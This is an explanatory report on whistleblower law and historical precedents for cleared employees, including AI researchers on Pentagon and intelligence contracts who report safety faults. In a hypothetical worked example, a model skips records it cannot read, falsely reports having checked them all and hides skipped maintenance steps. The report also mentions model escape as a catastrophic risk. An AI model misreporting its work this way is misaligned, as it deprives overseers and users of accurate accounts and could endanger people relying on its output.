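Federal law forbids officials from taking away a clearance in retaliation for a protected disclosure. Complaints under that law go to the agency and to inspectors general, and courts can't review the outcome.

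### Reports about Pentagon contracts

The main whistleblower law for most people working on a Pentagon contract is 10 U.S.C. § 4701. According to the National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors*, it protects disclosures that an employee reasonably believes are evidence of gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, a violation of law related to a contract, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

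The danger clause is the most useful for a safety researcher because she doesn't have to show that anyone broke the law. It doesn't cover a general fear that models are becoming too capable. Courts interpreting the same words in the law for federal employees have considered how likely, how soon and how serious the harm would be. By that test, the clause would probably cover a model that hides skipped steps in an aircraft's maintenance record, but not one that hides them in a budget summary.

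The recipient matters as much as the content. The employee can go to a member of Congress, a congressional committee, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office, law enforcement or the Pentagon officials who oversee the contract. She can also go to someone at her company who is responsible for investigating or correcting misconduct. Her direct manager may not have that responsibility, and journalists are not among the permitted recipients.

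If the company punishes a cleared employee for a protected disclosure, she has three years to complain to the Pentagon's Inspector General. The department can order the company to reinstate her with back pay. If the department refuses, or takes longer than 210 days, she can sue the company in federal court, and the company can't make her sign away that right in advance. The law gives no new right to disclose classified information, so she must still send classified evidence through a secure channel to someone authorised to see it.

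### Reports about intelligence work

Section 4701 does not apply to the intelligence community, which includes the National Security Agency (NSA) and several other parts of the Pentagon. If two researchers at the same company found the same fault in the same model, one while working for the Army and the other while working for the NSA, only the first could rely on section 4701.

In 2018, Congress extended a separate law, 50 U.S.C. § 3234, to employees of intelligence contractors. It protects similar disclosures, including those about a substantial and specific danger, but to a narrower list of recipients. The list includes the Director of National Intelligence, the relevant inspectors general, the head of the contracting agency, certain supervisors, and the House and Senate intelligence committees. It does not include the Armed Services committees, though a researcher on a military project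 might think of them first.

The law also provides a weaker remedy. It leaves enforcement to the President, who in practice acts through inspectors general and a review panel, and it doesn't give the employee a right to sue her company.

A 1998 law also sets out how intelligence employees and contractors can take a classified "urgent concern" to Congress. They report it to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general doesn't forward the complaint, or forwards it inaccurately, the employee can contact the committees directly. The employee must first give notice and follow the agency head's instructions on security.

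An urgent concern can be a serious problem or a violation of law in an intelligence activity, but not a difference of opinion about public policy. That exclusion could hinder safety dissent. If a researcher claims that a model is too unreliable for surveillance analysis, an agency might call her claim a disagreement about acceptable risk. She would have a better case if she reported a specific failure, such as false entries in intelligence summaries, without arguing about whether the model should be used.

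### Congress and the November contractor order

Members of Congress may receive classified information by virtue of their office, but their staff need clearances. Presidents have long claimed the power to control how classified information reaches Congress, and legislators have never fully accepted that claim. A contractor's employee who takes classified evidence straight to a committee may be within her rights, but the executive branch may still dispute that. Going to an inspector general first reduces the risk of a dispute.

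On 20 November 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14438, *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (White House, 2026). Contractors must immediately tell the White House and the contracting agency about any congressional request concerning their work or communications with the executive branch. They must also withhold communications that either the White House or the agency considers privileged. According to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026), these requirements apply even to requests that Congress made before the order.

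The order does not mention employees, and The National Law Review concludes that it leaves the contractor whistleblower laws in place. A researcher who writes to a committee on her own initiative is not responding to a congressional request. But if the committee then asks her company for the test logs, the company must alert the White House, and officials could infer that someone had talked. The committee might also be left with her account but no documents to support it.

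The whistleblower laws don't protect the company either, as Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, noted in FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*. The government could threaten to end the contract of a company that answered Congress in full. That would give its managers a reason to discourage employees from going to Congress, although punishing someone for a protected disclosure would still be illegal.

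Tillipman called the order "clearly unconstitutional". Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, called it "blatantly unlawful" (The National Law Review, *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress*). The White House argues that agencies can't work closely with contractors if they fear that confidential discussions will leak.

That argument has some merit, since officials may be less frank with a company whose emails could appear at a hearing. But the order covers every congressional request to a contractor about its federal work, however ordinary the subject. The order may also take time to affect any AI company. Moore & Van Allen's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Notify the White House* (2026) notes that it is not self-executing and sets no deadline for the guidance agencies will need.

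### Officers and the Pentagon's inspectors general

As members of the armed forces, the executives in Detachment 201 have a different protection under 10 U.S.C. § 1034. The law stops commanders from blocking their lawful contact with Congress or an inspector general and forbids reprisals for that contact. It also protects certain reports to the chain of command, including reports of a substantial and specific danger.

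If an executive learned during a drill that the Army was ignoring a dangerous fault and reported it, the Army therefore could not lawfully give her a bad evaluation or take away an assignment in response. The law covers military personnel actions. It was not written for cases where her company demotes her because the report annoyed a customer, and it does not cover her civilian staff.

On 30 September 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth changed how the military handles complaints to inspectors general. He told generals and admirals that day that the system had been "weaponized" and that complaints had sidetracked careers and left people in limbo. He promised to end frivolous, anonymous and repeat complaints.

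Robert Garcia and Adam Smith, the senior Democrats on the House Oversight and Armed Services committees, objected to Hegseth's memo in a letter that November. According to House Oversight Democrats (2025), the memo required a credibility assessment within seven duty days of a complaint and written updates to the complaint's subject every 14 days. It barred most investigations of events more than a year old unless "new compelling evidence" emerged. It linked concerns about repeat complainants to the military crime of making false statements. The letter cited a second memo as evidence that Hegseth intended to end anonymous complaints.

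Hegseth's objection to delay was reasonable, because an investigation that lasts for years can ruin an innocent officer's career, and a quick initial review could dismiss weak cases. But seven days is very little time to assess an allegation about an AI system, because the investigator may need logs, a secure room and someone who understands the model. Regular updates could also help the person under investigation work out who complained. The Democrats were right that the memo's undefined terms made these problems worse.

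The changes probably matter more to officers than to company researchers. Hegseth addressed the memo to the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force, who have their own inspectors general. A contractor's employee can complain to the Pentagon's independent Inspector General under section 4701, and a memo can't shorten the three years that Congress gave her to do so. But few researchers would know this, and one who had heard only that the Pentagon was cracking down on complaints might decide not to make one.

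### Laws written for AI companies

Older whistleblower laws mostly protect reports that someone has broken the law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives this as the main reason AI employees need a law of their own, because the risks that worried the signatories of a 2024 open letter from OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff weren't illegal yet. The danger clauses for federal contractors partly fill that gap, but only for employees of companies with government work.

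California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. That group probably includes most alignment researchers and excludes many other engineers. These employees can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, their own managers, or a colleague in a similar safety role who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and brief their directors at least quarterly.

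The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". The Act limits that term to risks, such as help with making biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control, where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that sometimes conceals its mistakes wouldn't necessarily pose such a risk.

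SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. A researcher worried about how the Pentagon uses a model might therefore have no protection under the law, even if the possible harm were enormous. As a state law, SB 53 also can't authorise anyone to reveal federal secrets.

SB 53 might not survive in its present form. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft bill in June 2026 that would block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Lawyers could argue over whether the bill would block SB 53's employment protections as well as its safety rules.

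The European Union relies on its general whistleblower directive, which its AI Act extends to reports of violations of the Act. The directive allows public disclosure in limited cases, such as when the authorities fail to act on a report or the public is in imminent danger. No American law described here protects a disclosure to the press on those grounds. However, the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the directive doesn't override national rules on classified information. The directive would mainly help someone working for a company in an EU country, such as an engineer in Dublin worried about a commercial model.

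US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act with bipartisan support on 15 May 2025. In late September 2026, he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It will lapse if it has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

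The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law, weaknesses that could let outsiders steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, from a group that supports AI whistleblowers, adds that the bill would override restrictive nondisclosure agreements, let employees avoid forced arbitration and provide double back pay. The bill would most help an uncleared engineer at a company with no federal contracts, who now has the least protection. It would not legalize giving classified evidence to someone without clearance.

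The Information reported that AI companies have lobbied against laws containing such protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. The objection is weak for disclosures to the government, because federal trade secret law already gives immunity to people who confidentially disclose a trade secret to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The objection is stronger for disclosures to the press, but Grassley's bill doesn't protect those.

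### One researcher, two findings

Suppose a cleared alignment researcher in California works on the commercial and military versions of a model. In the company's own tests, the model skips records it can't read and then reports that it has checked them all. On a classified Army network, she sees it do the same with reports about enemy air defences. The contract's classification guide makes those results Secret.

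| Possible recipient | Finding from the company's own tests | Finding from the classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Her uncleared manager | Yes. SB 53 protects the report if it meets the Act's conditions. | No. She can share an unclassified version once an authorised official approves it. |
| The board | Yes, preferably through the company's reporting channel. | Only directors with a clearance and a need to know, in an approved setting. |
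| The California Attorney General | Yes. SB 53 protects her if she reasonably suspects a violation of the Act or a catastrophic risk. | No, unless the Army authorises it. State law can't. |
| A congressional committee | Yes. Section 4701 may protect her if the fault poses a substantial and specific danger. | Yes, through a secure channel to authorised recipients. Going first to an inspector general is safer. |
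| The press | It is not a secrecy crime, but she could breach her company's confidentiality agreement and has little protection from dismissal. | No. She would risk prosecution and the loss of her clearance. |

She can tell many people about the company finding, but her legal protection is uncertain. Skipped records in an office task are unlikely to amount to a catastrophic risk. She would have a stronger case under SB 53 if the company had promised in a published safety framework to investigate such behaviour and then failed to do so, because that would violate the Act. She would also have a case if the company had made a materially misleading public statement about catastrophic risk.

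She may be better protected when reporting the classified finding, provided she chooses the right recipient. Missing air defence reports could get a pilot killed, which is much easier to describe as a specific danger. A company lawyer might still dispute whether a risk to military personnel concerns "public" safety. Since the customer is the Army, she can use section 4701. If the customer were an intelligence agency, she would have to use section 3234, which has a shorter list of recipients.

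She could give her manager all the evidence from the company's tests and ask for a fix to both versions, which might be enough. But if the manager decided that a fault in office software could wait three months, she couldn't mention the air defence reports to explain why the fix was urgent. She would then need an approved sentence, such as "the fault also affects a government user", or a cleared executive who could hear the rest.

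She can tell an ordinary employment lawyer everything about the company's tests, but she can discuss the classified results only with a lawyer whom the government has cleared and authorised to receive them. She can ask an inspector general's office how to arrange this, but she should not describe the fault over an ordinary telephone line.

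## Historical cases of commissioned executives and cleared dissenters

The law determines whom a cleared employee may tell about a danger, but we can't predict from it how managers and officials will treat her once she does. There are few public records of such treatment at AI companies. Older cases are better documented because archivists, courts and congressional auditors have had decades to open the files.

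### Knudsen and the dollar-a-year men

William Knudsen was president of General Motors when President Roosevelt asked him in 1940 to help organise American arms production. He resigned from the company and worked for a dollar a year, as Military Trader's *Remembering ‘Big Bill’* recounts. In January 1942 Roosevelt put Donald Nelson in charge of a new War Production Board, which took over Knudsen's work. About two weeks later Roosevelt made Knudsen a lieutenant general and director of production under the Under Secretary of War. According to the American Legion's *Lt. Gen. William S. Knudsen*, no other civilian has entered the Army at so high a rank.

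Roosevelt wanted Knudsen to have the rank because "there may be generals who will try to pull rank on you", according to the encyclopedia entry *William S. Knudsen*. The Army has made a similar argument for Detachment 201, but the argument fits Knudsen better because he worked with generals full-time for more than three years.

Knudsen gave up his company post, whereas the members of Detachment 201 can keep theirs. A General Motors engineer who worried about a tank's brakes in 1943 didn't have to raise the problem with a boss who was also a general. But Knudsen returned to industry on 1 June 1945, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Lieutenant General William Signius Knudsen*, and a month later he was back on General Motors' board. An officer who hopes to return to his old company still has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

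Other business officials of the period are a closer match for Detachment 201. The government paid these "dollar-a-year men" a token salary, and many stayed on their companies' payrolls. In January 1942, a Senate committee under Harry Truman, which investigated waste and favouritism in the war programme, criticised the arrangement because such men "subconsciously reflect the opinions and conclusions which they formerly reached" as managers of large companies. It was referring to their views on taxes, new factories and how much profit war contracts should allow. Irving Howe (1942) and Albert Glotzer (1942) both quoted the passage in the Trotskyist press. Both wanted to abolish private industry, so their commentary is partisan, but their quotations agree.

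Because the committee used the word "subconsciously," its criticism applied even to honest men. Recusal does little about an outlook that an official brings to every meeting, and an executive who moves between the Army and an AI company could carry such an outlook from either one to the other.

Nelson kept the dollar-a-year men anyway. Time reported that he considered their talents essential to the war effort. According to Glotzer, he argued that he couldn't get such qualified people if they had to give up their private incomes for government salaries of about $10,000. The Army also justifies Detachment 201 by the need for scarce expertise.

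The committee kept investigating the problem, and its report *National defense. Investigation of national defense program* (Truman, 1942) covered charges by Robert Guthrie, a former official of the production board, about how dollar-a-year men had managed the conversion of consumer industries to war work. According to the U.S. Senate, Truman had also asked the public in a radio address to send the committee facts about irregularities. An employee who distrusted a company's allies in Washington could therefore write to the committee, which was separate from both.

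By 1953 the Senate was less tolerant of divided interests. Charles Wilson, another president of General Motors, owned 40,000 of its shares when President Eisenhower chose him as defense secretary. American Heritage's *How one of our most enlightened business leaders* describes the shareholding as a clear conflict, since the company was then the country's largest defense contractor. Wilson agreed to sell the shares before the Senate confirmed him, whereas a lieutenant colonel in the Reserve does not need Senate confirmation.

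These cases support concerns about conflicts of interest more than concerns about employees staying silent. Truman's investigators asked whether businessmen were steering contracts and policy, and the surviving criticism contains nothing about whether engineers at their companies withheld warnings.

### The Chicago scientists in 1945

In June 1945, while the atomic bomb project was still secret, seven scientists with clearances at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago objected to plans for the bomb's use. Their objections became known as the Franck Report, after their chairman, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist James Franck. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would lead to a nuclear arms race, and urged the government to demonstrate the bomb first in a desert or on a barren island, before observers from other countries.

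Franck took the report to Washington, where he and Arthur Compton, who oversaw the laboratory, left it at the office of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Compton added a note pointing out that the report left out the lives that a longer war might cost. Four days later a panel of four senior scientists, including Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. It is unclear whether Stimson read the report.

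Leo Szilard, a physicist who had worked on the Franck Report, then tried to reach President Truman. In July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the terms he would impose on Japan and Japan had refused to surrender. Sixty-nine colleagues signed with Szilard, including the physicist Eugene Wigner and the head of the biology division, as well as research assistants, junior chemists and a technician. At least two were soldiers in the Special Engineer Detachment, a unit for people with technical training, so even people under military law felt able to sign.

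Clearances made this dissent possible, because nobody outside the project could have written the petition and cleared colleagues could discuss it with one another. Howard Gest, who signed at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, recalled in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* that meetings were held there and at Chicago on the political implications of atomic energy. In a cover letter marked "Secret", Szilard asked group leaders to give every member a chance to sign (Szilard (1945), in *Szilard Petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*).

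Because of secrecy, the petition also had to go through the organisation whose plans it questioned. Szilard gave it to Compton, who sent it to Col. Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Gen. Leslie Groves, the head of the project. Groves held it until 1 August, then sent it to Stimson's office. Truman was still in Europe, and there is no sign that he saw it before Hiroshima was bombed on 6 August.

Groves later looked for evidence that he could use to punish Szilard. According to the Nuclear Museum, he wrote to Winston Churchill's scientific adviser to ask whether Szilard had mentioned secrets to the British. He found nothing. Less is known about what happened to the junior signers. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online with notes, found two official lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the dates when they left the project. He concluded that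 officials had probably used the lists for retaliation. His suspicion is reasonable, but the project was shrinking after the war, and a departure date doesn't show that anyone was forced out.

Before Hiroshima, the government had a strong reason to keep the documents secret, because publishing them would have revealed the bomb to Japan. That reason became much weaker afterwards, since the petition contains moral and political arguments but no design information. Even so, after Japan surrendered, the Manhattan District, the Army organisation that ran the project, wrote to Szilard that the limits on releasing information still applied. In May 1946 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published the Franck Report with some passages removed. The National Archives' copy of Szilard's cover letter has a declassification stamp from November 1961.

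Researchers at AI companies have more freedom than Szilard did, because most of their models are commercial products. On a classified contract, however, a researcher who objected to how the Pentagon planned to use a model might, like Szilard, have to send her objection through the officials who made the plan. She would also be disputing how the technology is used, as he was, and whistleblower laws protect such objections less clearly than reports of a specific fault.

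### Oppenheimer's clearance

After the war Oppenheimer chaired the main scientific advisory committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over nuclear weapons. In October 1949 the committee advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Three months later Truman decided to go ahead, but he had received the objection from people who knew the classified details.

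In December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. Nichols, who had handled Szilard's petition and was now the commission's general manager, signed the list of charges. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's past associations with communists and his false statements to security officers about a wartime approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. The list also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

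The hearing the following spring was unfair in ways that still matter to anyone defending a clearance. Oppenheimer's lead lawyer lacked a clearance and had to leave the room when witnesses discussed secrets. The FBI had been listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. The hearing board found him loyal but recommended, two to one, against restoring his access. The commissioners agreed, four to one, on 29 June 1954, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire.

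The commissioners said they based their decision on Oppenheimer's character and associations, not on his advice about the hydrogen bomb. They had evidence for this, including his admission that he had lied to security officers. But the commission had known most of it for years and had still cleared him in 1947. The changes since then included his advice on the bomb and the enemies it had made him. Outsiders still can't tell how much each motive contributed to the decision. It could be just as hard to tell why someone lost a clearance today after giving an unwelcome warning, if her file also contained an old debt or an undeclared foreign contact.

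Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision in December 2022 because the commission had broken its own rules. She did not decide whether Oppenheimer should have kept his clearance. He had died 55 years earlier, so the annulment repaired his reputation but could not return him to advising the government.

Oppenheimer was far more famous than an engineer at an AI company, and the hunt for communists in the early 1950s has no exact modern equivalent. The case also didn't silence everyone. Hundreds of scientists with clearances at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory he had once directed, signed a protest on his behalf.

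### Woodruff and the X-ray laser

Of these cases, Roy Woodruff's dispute is the most similar to one that might arise inside an AI company. He led nuclear weapons design at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which the University of California ran for the Department of Energy. In the 1980s the laboratory was working on an X-ray laser, powered by a nuclear explosion, for President Reagan's missile defence programme. Edward Teller, who had helped found the laboratory and had testified against Oppenheimer, promoted the laser to senior officials. Woodruff thought Teller was overselling it.

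The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency (now the Government Accountability Office), reconstructed the dispute in *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988). In December 1983 Teller told the President's science adviser, George Keyworth, that test results were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Woodruff drafted a letter saying that the agreement was only qualitative and that major physics questions remained. Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, preferred that Woodruff not send it, and he didn't.

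A year later Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, and claimed that a single laser module the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down every Soviet land-based missile. The design was still mostly theoretical. Woodruff drafted another letter, calling a weapon close to that description "Not impossible, but very unlikely". Batzel again preferred that he not send it. Batzel told GAO that he had no problem with the technical comments, but he objected to Woodruff asking Nitze for specific funding and wanted him to make his case in person.

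On 7 February 1985 Woodruff briefed Nitze for about two hours, went through Teller's letter in detail and, by his own account, had ample opportunity to state his views. He had also met Keyworth the year before. His clearance plainly helped his dissent to be heard, because no outside critic could have discussed the secret results with Nitze. But Woodruff left no document behind, and he never reached the national security adviser, who had received a similar letter from Teller, or the director of the CIA, whom Teller's colleague Lowell Wood had briefed.

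Woodruff resigned his management post in October 1985. He later filed a grievance with the university, saying that Batzel had punished him. He said the laboratory reduced him to entry-level status after he made his allegations. In October 1987 he won a promise of a job with "suitable" status, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Probes Report That Teller Gave Misleading ‘Star Wars’ Data*.

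Woodruff was not clearly right about everything. GAO found that he and the laboratory's official representatives had made claims similar to most of those he attacked. In a memorandum of January 1984, he described two of three test measurements as being "in excellent quantitative agreement with predictions". The scientists GAO interviewed disagreed on whether Teller's statements were accurate, and officials who had received the statements told an Energy Department investigator that they didn't feel misled.

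GAO's comparison had a serious weakness, however. It used the laboratory's official statements as the standard without checking their accuracy, and it did not examine Woodruff's grievance. If the official statements were also too optimistic, Teller's would look normal beside them. Representative Pete Stark asked for a retraction, but GAO refused, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989). The government never built the weapon, which supports Woodruff's caution, although funding cuts could also have stopped it.

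Classification made it hard for the public to judge the argument. In the published version of its report, GAO replaced Teller's predicted dates with phrases such as "in the foreseeable future", so readers couldn't tell what dates he had given. After Woodruff resigned, *Science* reported that badly calibrated equipment had cast doubt on a successful test. The laboratory said that secrecy prevented it from commenting on the article's accuracy, but that it was satisfied with the programme's progress (Los Angeles Times' *Research Scientist Resigns Administrative Post at Weapons Lab*). An AI company with a classified contract could likewise express confidence in a model while declining to discuss a fault.

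In 1988, Energy Secretary John Herrington said that disagreements should be "fought out inside the lab" and that opponents of missile defence were using Woodruff, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*. He also said he backed Teller, so any Livermore scientist who read his remarks knew which side the laboratory's main funder was on. Woodruff told the newspaper that he had noticed "subtle" attempts to keep information from him in his new job and had put his house up for sale in case he had to leave.

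The laboratory depended on one customer, while AI companies have many. But the same basic situation could easily recur at an AI company, with a well-connected senior figure telling the government that a system will work, the manager responsible for it disagreeing, and the head of the company letting the manager object orally but not in writing.

### Drake and the NSA audit

Thomas Drake joined the NSA as a senior executive in 2001. He came to believe that the agency was wasting money on Trailblazer, a large system for analysing digital communications that it had chosen over a cheaper one called ThinThread. He also thought that some of the agency's surveillance was illegal. The Intercept's *Vindication for Edward Snowden from a New Player in NSA Whistleblowing Saga* (2016) reports that he took his concerns first to senior NSA officials and then to members of Congress and their staff.

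In 2002 a congressional staff member, Diane Roark, and three former NSA officials complained to the Pentagon's Inspector General. Drake supported them confidentially because he still worked at the agency, according to the Washington Examiner's *Claim*. The complaint led to a full audit, described in the Inspector General's heavily redacted *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004). POGO's *Inspector General's Report Backs NSA Whistleblower's Allegations of Waste* quotes the auditors' conclusion that the NSA was using resources inefficiently and might be developing a less capable system that would take longer and cost significantly more.

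Investigators with access to the secrets took the complaint seriously and largely agreed with its criticism of the programme, so the official channel had worked in that respect. The NSA replied that the draft contained wrong or misleading information, and it rejected two of the six recommendations. The public could not read any of this because the audit was Top Secret. Drake later said he contacted a newspaper reporter after the Inspector General's findings were classified, according to The Washington Times (2011).

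In April 2010 prosecutors charged Thomas Drake with ten felonies. Smithsonian Magazine's *Leaks and the Law* lists five counts under the Espionage Act, one of obstructing justice and four of lying to the FBI. The Espionage Act counts accused him of keeping classified documents, and prosecutors never charged him with giving secrets to the press. Steven Aftergood (2011) noted in *Settlement Reached in Thomas Drake “Leak” Case* that Drake denied doing so.

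In June 2011, just before his trial, Drake pleaded guilty to a single misdemeanour, exceeding his authorised access to a government computer. He admitted taking information from the NSA's internal network and giving it to someone not authorised to receive it. According to the Department of Justice's *Former NSA Senior Executive Pleads Guilty to Unauthorized Access of Government Computer* (2011), prosecutors dropped the felony charges because the judge's rulings would have required them to show highly classified material at a public trial. Drake received a year's probation and community service. He had resigned under pressure in 2008 and was by then working in an Apple shop.

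Prosecutors charged Drake over his handling of information, not over his complaint. But John Crane, a former official in the Inspector General's office, alleged that colleagues had revealed Drake's identity to the Justice Department and then withheld or perhaps destroyed evidence that could have helped him. If that is true, complaining through the official channel exposed Drake to the investigation.

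Investigators rejected the allegation that evidence was improperly destroyed. Government Executive's *Pentagon IG Staff Cleared of Misconduct Charges, Anti-Semitism* (2018) reports that the Justice Department's inspector general found no evidence of it and that the Office of Special Counsel, which reviews federal whistleblower complaints, considered the findings reasonable. The National Archives (2018) closed its own inquiry after learning that the auditors' supporting records still existed. Crane said that the investigators had shielded misconduct. The investigators' published conclusions about documents don't settle whether anyone passed on Drake's name.

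Drake worked for the government, so his case shows more about intelligence agencies than about companies. Still, a cleared AI researcher on an NSA contract would also depend on an inspector general to keep her name confidential. She would have legal protections against retaliation that Drake lacked, but they would not cover her if she grew frustrated with the official channel and gave classified evidence to a reporter.

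### The warnings that left no record

These cases became public for reasons that had little to do with how serious the warnings were. A group opposed to missile defence released the details of Woodruff's dispute, and prosecutors made Drake famous by charging him. If Woodruff had dropped the matter after Batzel stopped his first letter, the GAO would probably not have written its report, and historians might know only Teller's version.

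Warnings that worked are missing from the known cases too, because when a laboratory director agrees with a correction and sends it to Washington, nobody has a reason to file a grievance or call a reporter. The known cases therefore can't show how often clearances silence people or help them, and adding more famous ones would not fix this. Szilard and Oppenheimer are also poor guides to how an ordinary employee would fare, because both had international reputations and powerful friends.

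The Trailblazer audit provides rare evidence about less famous people. The auditors wrote that many of the NSA and contractor staff they interviewed asked them not to reveal their names "for fear of management reprisal", even though these staff had clearances and the auditors were entitled to hear them. The auditors did not say how many people made this request, or how many others had declined to talk.

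## Staff dissent at AI companies from 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, employees of AI companies have criticised their employers in open letters, a court brief, a complaint to a regulator and several public departures. Over the same period, OpenAI and Anthropic set up offices for classified work, and the Army Reserve commissioned executives from OpenAI and Meta. The amount of public dissent is therefore a rough check on whether ties to the state have kept staff quiet, though a clearance could silence a few people without noticeably reducing it.

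### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on OpenAI's governance and safety teams for two years, resigned in April 2024 because he thought the company was neglecting safety to build more powerful models faster. On 11 May he revealed on the online forum LessWrong that he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. According to AIWI, he gave up vested shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. News outlets valued the shares at $1.7 million to $2 million.

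Six days later the journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement in Vox. Departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI appears to have used such terms since 2017, and more than 500 people may have signed them.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said he hadn't known that the company could take back shares. Vox then reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved the provision allowing this. OpenAI told former staff that it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares and never would. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement and released most of the people who had signed it.

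For about seven years, outsiders couldn't know that a contract might be part of the reason former employees rarely criticised OpenAI. The threat of losing money was enough to keep the agreement itself secret. Even after refusing to sign it, Kokotajlo said he was "still not completely free to speak", because he had accepted confidentiality obligations when he joined.

### The 2024 letter and the SEC complaint

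On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from telling the public about serious risks. They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, to set up anonymous reporting, to support open criticism, and not to punish staff who shared confidential information about risks.

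Six of the thirteen signatories stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who gave his name. He still leads a research team there, so signing evidently didn't end his career.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the group for offering few details. That was a weakness, because readers couldn't judge how serious the dangers were. But the signatories were objecting to agreements that stopped them from giving details, and they would have had to break those agreements to make a better case.

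In July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. They alleged that the company's nondisclosure agreements broke federal whistleblower law by discouraging staff from going to regulators. Their argument was narrower than the open letter's and could succeed without proof that any model was dangerous. AIWI knew of no public action by the SEC in response.

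The complaint got attention in Congress. Five senators asked Altman to confirm that OpenAI had removed any terms that could penalise employees for raising concerns. In August, Senator Chuck Grassley asked how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer who had signed the letter, testified to the Senate in September that companies were rushing to build advanced AI without knowing how to make it safe.

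### What the companies promised afterwards

OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline for staff in April 2024. AIWI dates the company's Raising Concerns Policy to April in one place and October in another, probably because OpenAI adopted the policy before posting it on its website. The policy, which OpenAI expanded in January 2026, forbids retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies. AIWI doubted that the ban on retaliation was legally binding and couldn't tell how independent the people handling complaints were from OpenAI's lawyers and executives.

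Anthropic's standard severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones. By January 2026 Anthropic had described its reporting policy and promised to publish it, but OpenAI was the only major AI company to have published its policy in full.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, rates companies on whether they have stated that nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements can't prevent safety whistleblowing. Anthropic scored ten out of ten, OpenAI and Google seven, and Meta and xAI zero. A zero means the company has published no such statement, not that it punishes anyone. Meta's staff had less public assurance than OpenAI's, so they might have been more cautious even if their technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, had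 not joined the Army.

A company can waive only its own agreements, so an Anthropic employee with a security clearance would still have a lifelong duty to the government to keep classified information secret.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. That September it insisted on having them for "all lawful uses", according to an Anthropic court filing described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In a memo of 9 January 2026, the Pentagon told officials to put similar wording in all AI contracts.

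The New American's *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands for AI* quotes the memo's statement that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An engineer who wanted to delay a military model because it behaved unpredictably would have been arguing against that policy.

Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to autonomous weapons on technical safety grounds, arguing that current AI was too unreliable to choose and kill targets by itself. His objection to surveillance was mainly about civil liberties. He argued that the law hadn't caught up with AI, which could combine legally purchased data into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

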